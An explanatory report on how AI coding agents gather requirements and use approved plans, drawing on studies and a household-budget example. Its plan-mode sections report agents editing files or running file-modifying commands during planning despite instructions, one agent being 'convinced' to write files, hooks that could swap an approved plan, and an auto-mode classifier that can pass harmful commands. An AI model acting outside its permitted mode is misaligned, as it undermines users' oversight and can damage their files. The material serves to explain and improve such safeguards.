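An *acceptance test* states a requirement as a situation and the result the user expects. For the budget workbook, one could be: "The balance is 500 euros, and bills of 600 euros are due before payday. The cell shows −100 in red." This is harder to misread than "warn us if we're running short", and anyone can check the finished workbook against it.

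A test also gives the couple something specific to object to. They may point out that 100 euros of the bills is for car insurance, which they pay from savings, so the cell should show zero. But a test covers only the case it describes, so the couple could approve ten tests without anyone thinking of a month when a salary arrives late.

#### Specification-driven development

In *specification-driven development*, the user and the system settle a full written specification before the system writes any code. GitHub's tool works this way.

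Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, provide some evidence on how a written document affects the finished software. In each of their 341 tasks, a model has to build a game, a small app or a website from a request of about 13 tokens. They also had a full requirements document for each task, listing 193 requirements on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote the software from one of three starting points. The scores in the table use a different method for each kind of software, so they are comparable only within a column.

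| What the agent received | Games | Small apps | Websites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The short request | 0.012 | 0.451 | 0.271 |
| A requirements document the model wrote from the request alone | 0.273 | 0.543 | 0.384 |
| A requirements document the model wrote after questioning a simulated user | 0.418 | 0.943 | 0.659 |

The middle row is more surprising, because the document contains nothing from the user beyond the original request. Writing it may lead the model to think through choices it would otherwise make by accident while coding. So even a user with no time to answer questions might get better results by asking for a specification first.

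The bottom row probably overstates what a real user could add. A model reconstructed the full requirements documents from each project's materials, which sometimes included the criteria for scoring the software. The simulated user answered from these documents, so its answers may have revealed those criteria to the agent.

The experiment also didn't have a person read and correct the specification, which is a very important step in specification-driven development. It therefore supports writing a specification but can't establish how much a user's corrections would add, or whether they would be worth the time.

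### Why good questions are not enough

A system can ask the right questions, get clear answers and still build the wrong thing if it doesn't combine answers given at different times, or if it keeps an assumption that a later answer contradicts.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 study, measured how well models do this. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

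*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that all 15 models tested did worse when information arrived in pieces over several messages, by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they reached 95.1% of their original scores, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. In a smaller experiment, the same problem appeared when instructions were split into just two pieces.

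The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. They took a model's 90th-percentile score on a task as its best case and its 10th-percentile score as its worst. The best case fell by only 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So the models could often still do the task, but the same conversation might go well one time and badly the next.

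One likely cause is that models give a complete answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then stick to that answer when the user adds new facts. Models also give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. In the budget example, the system might respond to the first message by building a sheet for each calendar month. When the couple mention in the third message that they get paid on the 25th, it might add a note to each sheet instead of rebuilding the sheets around that date.

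#### Starting again from a written list

Repeating the requirements helps, but where the system receives them also matters. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the requirements | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 76.6 |
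| One piece per message, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |

In the second and third rows, the model has been given every requirement by the time it gives its last answer. The 14-point difference seems to come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. So even after a successful interview, it is worth writing the requirements down, so that the system can start the work in a new conversation with the agreed list. The same goes for drafts made to find out what the user likes, since a rejected draft that stays in the conversation may influence the next one.

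The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the loss may be smaller with current ones. *MAIGO* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce this loss and uses the same kind of test. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adds document search to the test. In one of that paper's conditions, the assistant attempted an answer on 44.2% of its turns and asked for clarification on 40.7%.

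The set-up is also artificial. The simulated user just passes on the next piece of information, while a real user who saw calendar months would probably object. But the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs in the end, which real users may not. The researchers think their results probably underestimate the loss in real conversations.

#### Useful questions and poor documents

Chen and colleagues looked at the step between the answers and the written requirements. They had six models question a simulated user and write a requirements document for each of the 341 tasks. They counted a question as effective if it clarified at least one requirement on the full list. To score the document, they gave it one point for each requirement it covered, took away one for each it contradicted, and divided by the length of the list. A document that covers 120 of 193 requirements, contradicts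 25 and omits the rest scores

(120 − 25)/193 ≈ 0.49

which was about the average after questioning. Without questioning, the average was 0.21.

The models with the highest share of effective questions didn't write the best documents. About 33% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions were effective, the highest share, but its documents scored 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents, scoring 0.73, though it had the lowest share of effective questions, at 20%. Chen and colleagues conclude that understanding and combining the answers is as important as asking good questions.

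Part of this has other explanations. The measure of questions is an average, so a model that asks a few obvious questions and stops can score higher than one that keeps asking and learns more in total. Gemini typically stopped after two or three rounds, whatever the user was like. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents without asking anything, so it was better at guessing what such software needs. The simulated user also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have made its answers easier for that model to interpret.

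Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar mismatch when they ran inside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They asked more effective questions but wrote worse documents. With the most cooperative type of user, the documents' scores fell by 15% and 24%. Chen and colleagues suggest having the model write the requirements outside the coding agent and then giving the agent the finished requirements, which would also let it start without the earlier conversation.

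#### Vague users and users who change their minds

The simulated users in this study came in three types, based on records of real developers working with coding agents. "Expert nitpickers" give detailed answers and keep to their goals. "Vague requesters" describe what they want in broad terms. "Mind changers" revise their requirements as they go.

| Type of user | Effective questions | Document score |
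| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert nitpicker | 45% | 0.61 |
| Vague requester | 18% | 0.43 |
| Mind changer | 21% | 0.44 |

The models learned most of what they needed from experts in the first few rounds. Mind changers often gave useful information later, so a model that stopped early could miss a revision. Most models questioned vague users for longer and learned little from each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol questioned them for 14 or 15 rounds, compared with two or three for an expert. Most people would lose patience with this, and if they are vague because they can't describe what they want, more questions may not help. After two or three vague answers in a row, a system could show a draft instead.

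*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests how systems handle changes of mind. It splits up tasks as the 2025 study does, but adds messages in which the user proposes changing a requirement and then accepts or rejects the change. If the couple suggest switching to calendar months and then decide against it, the workbook should still run from payday to payday.

#### Simulated users know what they want

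Chen and colleagues give all three types of requester the same requirements document and tell them how to behave, so even the vague requester has a full list of what it wants. They also score the results against that document. The requester that changes its mind can waver, but its final wishes are supposed to match what was written before the conversation began. If it settled on something else, a model that accurately recorded the new wishes would lose points.

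The researchers checked that the types behave differently. Two people read 180 conversations without being told the type and identified it correctly 95.8% of the time. This shows that the types are distinct, but not that they resemble real people. A real couple who have never discussed a matter might start arguing when asked a good question, and might give a different answer the next day.

Tests with simulated users can therefore measure whether a system obtains existing information and uses it properly. They are less informative about whether it helps people make up their minds. The staff at eSentire and the 26 people who wrote user stories described what they themselves wanted, but neither study involved building anything. In a more convincing test, people with a real need would use each method, and researchers would build what they asked for and check some weeks later whether they were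 still using it.

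## How an agent makes a plan and gets it approved

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default every time it wrote a file or ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one that lists or deletes files). Anthropic acknowledges in a product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that this rule meant nobody could start a large task and walk away.

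Anthropic introduced plan mode because users sometimes tune out such prompts. Users review, edit and approve one plan before anything happens, instead of approving each action. Anthropic says this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where it finds users most want to exercise judgement. It gives no figures for this, but it is plausible. The couple can't learn the budget period from a request to write to cells A1 to F40, but they can see in a plan that each sheet will cover a calendar month.

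### From reading to execution

The user turns on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by typing "/plan" before a request. The work then goes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The agent reads files and runs commands to explore. | Claude Code blocks edits in most sessions. |
| Asking | The agent asks about anything unclear. | Written instructions, which the agent may fail to follow |
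| Writing | The agent writes the plan. | Written instructions |
| Review | The user edits, rejects or approves the plan. | Claude Code shows the plan and waits. |
| Approval | The user chooses how closely to supervise the work. | Claude Code lifts the block on edits. |
| Execution | The agent makes the changes. | Permission settings limit single actions, but the plan itself is only an instruction. |

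Claude Code puts the agent's questions in a dialog box. The box used to close after a while and let the agent carry on without an answer. Anthropic has since made the box wait unless the user sets a time limit, so if the couple leave the room during the questions, the agent pauses instead of guessing.

At the review step, Anthropic gives the user three choices: approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Users could approve a plan by accident, because the shortcut that normally leaves plan mode approves the plan if they press it while the approval prompt is open.

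The first choice usually switches the agent to *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If the agent finds bills in a second currency while importing the bank records, it is more likely to guess how to convert them than it was during planning, so the review may be the couple's last good chance to settle such questions. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise, so people who never turn on plan mode get this nudge from their first message.

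Users can also add an option that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation. The experiments on split instructions support starting fresh this way, but clearing the conversation also removes anything the couple said that isn't in the plan. If they answered "no" when the agent asked about overwriting last year's file, the plan has to include that answer.

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software teams, advises engineers to keep revising a plan until a colleague who has never seen the conversation could do the work from the plan alone. It also advises them to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options the agent rejected.

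### Instructions and restrictions

An agent acts by sending requests to the program that runs it, such as a request to read or write a file. If developers don't want the agent to change anything, they can put an instruction in the text the model receives, or they can make the program block write requests. Blocking works even if the model overlooks or misjudges an instruction.

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) looked into which of these Claude Code used. In December 2025 he found that plan mode was mostly a short prompt, which Claude Code added to the conversation and backed up with reminders. The prompt contained instructions to edit only the plan file and to run nothing that would change the system. Ronacher had assumed that Claude Code's tools became read-only during planning, but the tools for editing files were still available, and the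 agent used one of them to write the plan.

The prompt also set out four phases:

1. Understand the request by reading the code and asking the user questions.
2. Design an approach.
3. Check the design against the request and ask any remaining questions.
4. Write the final plan, with the paths of the main files to change.

The plan was an ordinary text file with no special structure. When the agent finished the plan, it called another tool, which read the file and brought up the approval screen. Ronacher concluded that users could get much the same behaviour, except for the approval screen, by pasting in a similar prompt. Claude Code kept its plan file in a folder where he wouldn't normally see it. He preferred to plan in a file that he could see and edit, and to answer the agent's questions there.

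One line of the prompt limited the plan to the approach the agent recommended, leaving out the alternatives. This makes a plan shorter, but it can also hide that there was a choice, which matters a good deal when users haven't stated all their requirements. The couple may read "one sheet per month" without learning that the agent considered pay periods. They could find out by asking which options the agent rejected, as Anthropic advises in its lesson.

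Ronacher's analysis is good evidence of what the model was told, but weaker evidence that nothing else stopped the agent from editing files. He looked at prompts and tools, which might not show a check that the program makes after the model requests an edit. He also usually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, and such sessions may have had fewer checks than others.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where "bypass permissions" is available. This setting lets the agent do almost anything without asking, and the exception applies even if the user hasn't switched it on. Anthropic tells engineers in its lesson that Claude cannot edit files until they accept the plan, which is true of most sessions but not all.

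#### Commands that change files

An agent can delete a whole folder with a one-line shell command, so blocking its editing tool isn't enough to protect files while it plans. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* that a July 2026 release fixed a fault that let plan mode run file-modifying commands without authorisation.

For several versions after that, Claude Code asked the user about every command that wasn't on a fixed list of read-only ones, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Later versions let the classifier decide by default if auto mode is available. Asking the user brings back the frequent prompts that plan mode was supposed to reduce, but a classifier can let a harmful command through, and Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

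Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has also had this problem. A user named Carlos reported it on the company's forum in March 2026, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*. Someone replied that it was a known issue that happened occasionally. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, another user, Arya_Bhatt, found that the agent could be "convinced" to write files during planning, and proposed removing its write access instead of relying on instructions. According to the reply, plan mode should now edit only Markdown files, a plain-text format that Cursor uses for plans. That would protect the couple's workbook, but not any notes they keep in Markdown. These forum posts don't show how often such edits happen, but they confirm that an instruction alone sometimes fails.

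The agent also has to receive the plan that the user approved. Some organisations use hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. In cloud sessions of Anthropic's Cowork, a hook could replace the approved plan, or the user's answers to questions, before the agent read them. Anthropic (2026) has changed this so that the agent reads the originals.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

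Programmers often want to know how an agent will carry out a task, including which files it will change. People who make spreadsheets tend to care more about whether the result is useful. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel with this difference in mind and tried it out with 24 people. Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Copilot, Excel's AI assistant.

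The tool's designers illustrate it with an invented user, Khushi, who asks for a household budget. The agent asks about the period, her sources of income and a few other matters. She skips a question about charts because she has no opinion. When she sees the plan, she removes an irrelevant category for debt payments and decides she wants a chart after all. The example shows only how the designers hoped people would use the tool, but it is realistic that a draft plan would help someone decide something that a question had not.

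#### Short plans and visible assumptions

Kumar and colleagues limited plans to seven steps of one sentence each and told the agent to leave out implementation details. The user can add, delete, reorder and rewrite steps in a panel that stays open while the agent works, and can click a button to run only the first few steps.

They also told the agent never to repeat a question. If the user doesn't answer and the agent needs the information, it makes an assumption and includes it in the plan. At the time, Claude Code and Cursor made users answer every question on a multiple-choice card before they could continue. The prototype takes answers in the chat, so the couple can reply to the questions they care about and ignore the rest.

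This makes questions less of a burden on the user, who can skip one without effort and still comment when the assumption appears in the plan. However, the rule only covers questions the agent asked, so a choice the agent overlooked stays hidden.

#### Separate agents for planning and acting

At first, Kumar and colleagues gave a single agent the instructions for both planning and execution. It sometimes used the wrong tools, trying to edit the spreadsheet while it was planning or to edit the plan while it was carrying it out. They therefore split the work between two agents:

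| | Planning agent | Acting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet | Can read it | Can read and edit it |
| Plan | Can write and revise it | Can read it and mark steps as in progress or done |
| Takes over when | The user turns on plan mode | The user presses a button to execute the plan |

The planning agent has no tool for editing the spreadsheet, so it can't make changes even if it misreads its instructions. Withholding the tool is a stronger safeguard than a prompt, and simpler than a classifier that judges each command. This is easier to do for a spreadsheet agent, which developers can give a small set of tools, than for a coding agent, which needs shell commands to explore a project. The acting agent likewise can't rewrite the plan to match what it has done.

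Seven sentences can't hold everything the couple said about their budget, but both agents see the same conversation, so the acting agent can look back at their answers if it needs to. If a tool clears the conversation once the user approves the plan, as Claude Code can, the plan has to include more detail. Kumar and colleagues didn't test other length limits, so it isn't clear whether seven steps is the right number.

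### What plans contain in practice

Developers sometimes save an agent's plan alongside their code. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 public GitHub projects, looking in the folders where Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini would be expected to keep plans. They found 85 files in ten projects: 72 in Cursor's folder, 13 in Claude Code's and none in Gemini's.

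The plans had 876 words on average, and the longest had 5,227. At 250 words a minute, a user would need about three and a half minutes to read the average plan and 21 minutes to read the longest. Two researchers sorted the main sections by content:

| Type of section | Plans that had one |
| --- | --- |
| Implementation steps | 54 |
| Files and locations | 46 |
| Testing and validation | 40 |
| Project context | 29 |
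| Architecture and design | 26 |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 |
| Tools and build settings | 20 |
| Analysis and findings | 18 |
| Task breakdown | 13 |

Most of this guides whoever carries out the work. The list has no category for assumptions or open questions, although a section on constraints and decisions could include some. The researchers also sorted the plans by purpose and found many for maintaining code, building features and testing, but none for clarifying requirements.

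That last result may show less than it seems to, because Abubakar and colleagues gave each plan only one label, for its main purpose. A plan labeled as building a feature could also have settled several requirements. In plan mode, the agent also asks its questions before it writes the final plan, so the couple's answer about paydays may appear there only as a step that creates a sheet for each pay period.

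The sample is also very uneven. One project, a set of Salesforce tools for a code editor, supplied 66 of the 85 plans, and a single developer contributed 64 of those. Implementation steps were still the most common type of section in the other 19 plans, but 19 is too few to say much about plans in general. The search also couldn't find plans that developers kept on their own computers or saved in other folders. There may be far more of those, and they may include plans that developers rejected or rewrote heavily. Of the 85 files, 78 appeared in only one saved version, so the project history rarely shows what a user changed.

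Abubakar and colleagues recommend that a plan cover at least what to do, where to do it and how to check it, and suggest that a plan missing any of these is probably underspecified. Only 40 of the 85 plans had a section on testing, so the other 45 fall short unless they mention a test elsewhere. The standard is sensible for an agent that has to carry out the plan, but a plan can meet it and still rest on a wrong guess about what the user wants.

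### Two plans for the household budget

Suppose last year's file is one long list of payments, with thirty categories of which the couple used only ten after February. It doesn't reveal whether they budget by calendar month or by pay period. An agent might give them this plan:

1. Load `budget.xlsx` and copy its category list to a `Config` sheet.
2. Generate twelve sheets from the month-name list, each with a structured table.
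3. Parse the bank's CSV export, convert dates to ISO format and drop duplicate transaction IDs.
4. Assign categories by keyword lookup, with "Other" as the fallback.
5. Add `SUMIFS` totals and a stacked bar chart to a `Summary` sheet.
6. Save to the original path and check that the sheet totals match the CSV total.

The plan covers what to do, where to do it and how to check it. It also assumes that the couple budget by calendar month, that they want all thirty categories, that a bicycle for one partner is household spending, and that they want a record of past spending more than a warning before the money runs out. The last step overwrites last year's file. A programmer might notice that, but the couple could easily take "original path" for a technical detail. The check at the end would pass even if the budget period were wrong.

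An agent that followed the prototype's rules could write this instead:

1. Start a new workbook in euros and leave last year's file unchanged.
2. Make one sheet for each calendar month (assumed; you may prefer payday to payday).
3. Keep only the ten categories you used after February (assumed).
4. Set aside a twelfth of each yearly bill every month (assumed).
5. Count everything paid from the joint account as household spending, even if only one of you uses it (you skipped this question).
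6. Show how much is left after the bills still due that month.
7. Import the bank records and check each month's total against the bank's.

The couple can correct the second step without knowing anything about spreadsheets, and the fifth may prompt them to have the conversation they have been putting off about the bicycle. Plain language helps, but marking the assumptions matters more. The couple might understand "Make one sheet for each month" easily and still approve it without realising that they had an alternative.

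The first plan would be more useful to someone who had to check the import or maintain the workbook later. An agent could serve both readers by listing its assumptions first and the technical steps below them. But neither plan mentions that one partner opens files only on a phone, where twelve wide sheets may be almost unreadable.

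## Whether planning first improves the agent's work

A plan might improve an agent's work even if nobody reads it. An agent that lists its steps before it starts may realise that it needs last year's file to choose the categories, or may be less likely to forget the yearly bills while writing formulas. If so, planning would be worth the wait even for a couple who approve every plan without reading it.

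Asking a model to plan first is an older idea than plan mode. In 2023, a prompting method called Plan-and-Solve had language models divide a reasoning problem into parts before solving it, and researchers tried the same approach, called self-planning, on programming. Agents are a harder case because an agent may take a hundred actions after writing the plan and discover along the way that the plan was wrong.

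### Plans from weaker and stronger models

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested planning on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, using a fairly small coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They ran it inside Claude Code by redirecting the requests the program normally sends to Anthropic's models. In one condition, Qwen had up to 100 turns to fix each issue. In the others, a model first explored the code and wrote a short plan without changing anything, and Qwen then had up to 100 turns to carry it out.

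| Who wrote the plan | Issues solved |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model of the same family | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Qwen solved 27 more issues with its own plans than with no plans, and 75 more with Sonnet's plans. Opus has two figures because the researchers ran it with and without letting Claude Code pass small jobs to other models.

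Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the quality of the plans. But the planner had up to 500 turns to explore the code before Qwen's 100 turns began, while an agent without a plan had to explore within its 100, so some of the gain may come from reading more code. Giving the agent without a plan the same time to read would separate the two effects. The 15 points also partly reflect Sonnet's diagnosis of the bug, because a planner that has found the faulty function and worked out how to change it has already done much of the repair.

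Sonnet's plans worked better than Opus's, even though Opus was the more capable model. The researchers suggest that Opus may have assumed abilities that a small model lacks, while Sonnet spelled out more of the steps. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. An accountant could follow the step "Reconcile the accounts", for example, but most people would need it broken into smaller steps.

Writing its own plan helped Qwen less in two other programs for running coding agents, OpenCode (1.4 points) and mini-swe-agent (1.8). Two other models gained between 1.8 and 2.4 points from their own plans. A gain of 1.4 points is only seven issues, which could easily be chance, but all seven comparisons of this kind showed a gain.

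Some of the benefit may not require a written plan. The researchers trained Qwen on the planning stage of 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7. Qwen then solved 53.8% of the issues without writing a plan and 53.2% with one. When they trained it on both the planning and the repair, it solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one. Any training on successful runs might have helped, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on runs without plans. Still, an agent that already works in an orderly way seems to have less to gain from writing the steps down.

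### Why a sham plan is the right control

Adding a plan to an agent's instructions gives it guidance but also makes the prompt longer, which can distract it. The label "plan" might also make the agent work more methodically, whatever the text contains. Drug trials have a similar problem because some patients feel better just from taking a pill, so researchers give a comparison group a pill with no active ingredient.

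A sham plan serves as a control. It has the same length and label as the real plan, and the agent receives it at the same point, but it contains no useful guidance. If agents do better with the real plan than with the sham, the difference can't be due to the extra length or the label.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* using τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test that Deng and colleagues used to train their clarifier. The real plans were handwritten, one for each task, and every model received the same ones. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. The plan lists these steps: identify the customer, load the account and the order, find a larger bottle and a brighter lamp, present both exchanges with the change in price, wait for confirmation, and make the exchange. The sham plan is also 95 words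 long, but the researchers made it by taking words from the shop's policy and shuffling them into nonsense.

Across 265 pairs of runs matched by model and task, covering four models and 23 shop tasks, agents succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often with the real plan, or 19 extra successes. The 90% interval runs from 1.15 to 13.36 points. A 95% interval, which researchers report more often, would be wider and, by a rough calculation, would just reach zero. The evidence for a benefit is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming.

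The advantage of a real plan over no plan has two parts:

real − none = (real − sham) + (sham − none)

A sham plan that confused agents would make the real plan look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Agents scored 1.89 points higher with the sham than with no plan, with an interval from −3.45 to 7.09. In a separate experiment with six models and 16 shop tasks, agents completed 48.1% of runs with the real plan, 38.3% with the sham and 37.9% with neither. The sham again made little difference, though those samples weren't fully matched.

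Shuffling the plan's words can't rule out every other explanation. Testing a readable but general plan, such as "identify the customer, check the order, confirm before changing anything", would show whether agents need guidance on the particular task or just a reminder to be orderly.

#### When the plan contains the missing requirement

The plan for the lamp also gives the customer's order of preference: mains adapter, then battery, then USB. An agent in this test would normally have to learn this from the customer. Zhang and colleagues have no record of what information the plans' author could see. They acknowledge that attributing the result to planning assumes that the author used only information available before the work began. The software checked the plans for long passages copied from hidden parts of the task, but it couldn't detect paraphrases.

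Part of the 7.17 points may therefore come from a more complete request. If someone who knew the couple well wrote "they budget from payday to payday" into the agent's plan, that would help, but an agent writing its own plan couldn't include this detail without asking or finding evidence.

#### Which agents gained

The real plan raised success by about 13 points for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo and by about 4 points for Doubao Pro, but success fell by about 1 point for Kimi. Qwen and Kimi had similar success rates without a plan, 10% and 12%, so weak performance doesn't guarantee that a plan will help. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. This fits the idea that plans help agents keep track of long tasks, though the researchers treat it as exploratory because it comes from only one way of dividing 23 tasks.

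Agents had mixed results with plans they wrote themselves. Qwen did 17 points better with its own plans than with the sham, and about as well as with the handwritten ones. The other three models did worse with their own plans than with the handwritten ones, though those differences could be due to chance.

### Plans that change the first step but not the result

An agent can follow a plan closely without doing any better. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) chose tasks in which an agent had two useful things to look up, such as a hotel's ratings and its prices, and could start with either. For each task they used two plans that differed only in which lookup came first. Three models each worked through 40 complete tasks, three times with each plan and three times with no plan, for a total of 1,080 runs.

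The "effect on first choice" in the table is the share of runs that began with item A under the A-first plan, minus the share that did so under the B-first plan. An agent that always followed the plan would score 100 points. AgentDojo is a set of tasks in travel, email, messaging and banking applications.

| Tasks and model | Effect on first choice (points) | Success without a plan | Success, A first | Success, B first |
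| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Shop, GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| Shop, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.9 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 94.9 | 61.5% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.7 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
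| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Agents reliably followed the plan's first priority in eight of the nine groups. In the ninth, Gemini on AgentDojo, the agent often looked up something else first. With a plan, success rates ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one. Both extremes come from AgentDojo, where each percentage is based on 36 runs, so they represent seven fewer successes and three more. On the shop and airline tasks, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and every interval included or touched zero.

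These results are weak evidence against planning in general. An agent that reads a hotel's ratings and prices gets the same information in either order, so there is little reason for the order to matter. The intervals are also wide enough to include a useful benefit or a real harm. But the results show that when an agent follows a plan, that is no evidence that the plan is good. On the airline tasks, Gemini also processed about 50% more text with either plan, with no clear change in success.

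#### The agent's default

The title *The Default Trap* refers to the mistake of concluding that a plan has little effect when it tells the agent to do what it usually does anyway. In another part of the study, GPT-5.6 Luna began with item A in 84.9% of shop runs without a plan, 90.9% with the A-first plan, and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Comparing only the first two figures would miss the large effect of the B-first plan.

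Luna's default was also fairly arbitrary. In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records in a customer's account, and the share of runs that began with A fell from 96.7% to zero.

A simplified formula helps explain why studies of planning disagree. For a single step in a plan, let

- *f* be the chance that the agent takes the step with the plan
- *d* be the chance that it takes the step without the plan
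- *g* be the amount by which taking the step raises the chance of success

The gain from including the step is then roughly

(*f* − *d*) × *g*

For Luna's A-first plan, *f* − *d* is 0.06. Even if starting with A raised the chance of success by 20 points, the plan would add only 1.2 points. For the B-first plan, *f* − *d* is about 0.91, but starting with B seems to make little difference, so *g* and the gain are both close to zero. In *DCAS*, *g* was probably large, because a small model would often have missed the repair that Sonnet described. If a step lowers the chance of success, *g* is negative, and an agent that follows the plan does worse than one that ignores it.

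### How closely agents follow a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, altered a plan in several ways and measured both how closely agents followed it and whether they succeeded. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the analysis uses 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agents didn't write the plan. SWE-agent includes the same four phases in its instructions for every issue:

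1. Find the relevant code.
2. Write and run a test that reproduces the bug.
3. Change the code to fix the bug.
4. Test the fix.

The researchers' measure of *plan compliance* combines three scores. Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. For order, they note when each phase first occurred, find the longest series of phases in the planned order, and divide its length by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of step the agent took. The overall score is

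compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent finds the code, changes it and submits the result without testing. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of about 0.63. An agent that writes the test before looking at the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1, 0.75 and 1, which gives a compliance of about 0.91.

All four models solved fewer issues when the researchers removed the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer, because they still followed much of the same workflow, which they had presumably learned in training. The DeepSeek models tended to go straight from finding the code to changing it, and their results fell more, especially DeepSeek-R1's. These models had followed the plan less closely when they had it, so an agent can apparently benefit from a plan that it only partly follows.

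It is harder to tell whether closer compliance causes success. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more in the runs where they solved the issue. GPT-5 mini, if anything, complied more in the runs where it failed, because it often skipped the test that reproduces the issue when the issue was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. Its compliance therefore partly reflected how hard the issue was.

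#### Leaving out, adding and moving steps

Liu and colleagues found that agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. An agent without a plan falls back on its habits, but an agent given a plan may treat a gap in it as deliberate. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, for example, wrote tests to reproduce the problem more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only that phase. Similarly, an agent that would have thought of yearly bills on its own might leave them out if given a budget plan that covers only categories, totals and a chart.

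A technical fault caused some of the damage. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool requests in a form that SWE-agent couldn't read. This happened on 349 issues when the plan left out the test that reproduces the issue, and on 413 when the researchers did no more than add a final step to summarise the changes. Adding the summary hardly affected the other models. DeepSeek-R1's results are therefore better evidence of how easily a change in instructions can disrupt it than of the merits of either plan.

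Even a sensible step in a plan can do harm. After allowing for chance variation between runs, there were between 4 and 16 issues for each model that the agents solved only without a plan. With the plan, the agents wrote an incorrect test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug. Their success without the plan may also mean that a model had seen the published fix during training and didn't need to work it out.

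Adding a first step to the plan, running the project's existing tests, caused trouble for DeepSeek-V3. The long output seems to have led the agent to try to fix the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

The researchers also asked the models to fix each issue before writing a test to reproduce it. Devstral-small still wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order and solved 196 issues instead of 191, but this gain disappeared when the researchers counted only issues with consistent results across repeated runs.

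Repeating the original plan every five steps was the only change that helped consistently. Success rose for all four models, although compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers think that a plan loses influence as the conversation fills with file contents and error messages, and that reminders keep agents from straying into unrelated parts of a project. An agent building the household's workbook could likewise reread the plan before starting each sheet.

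#### Facts that appear during the work

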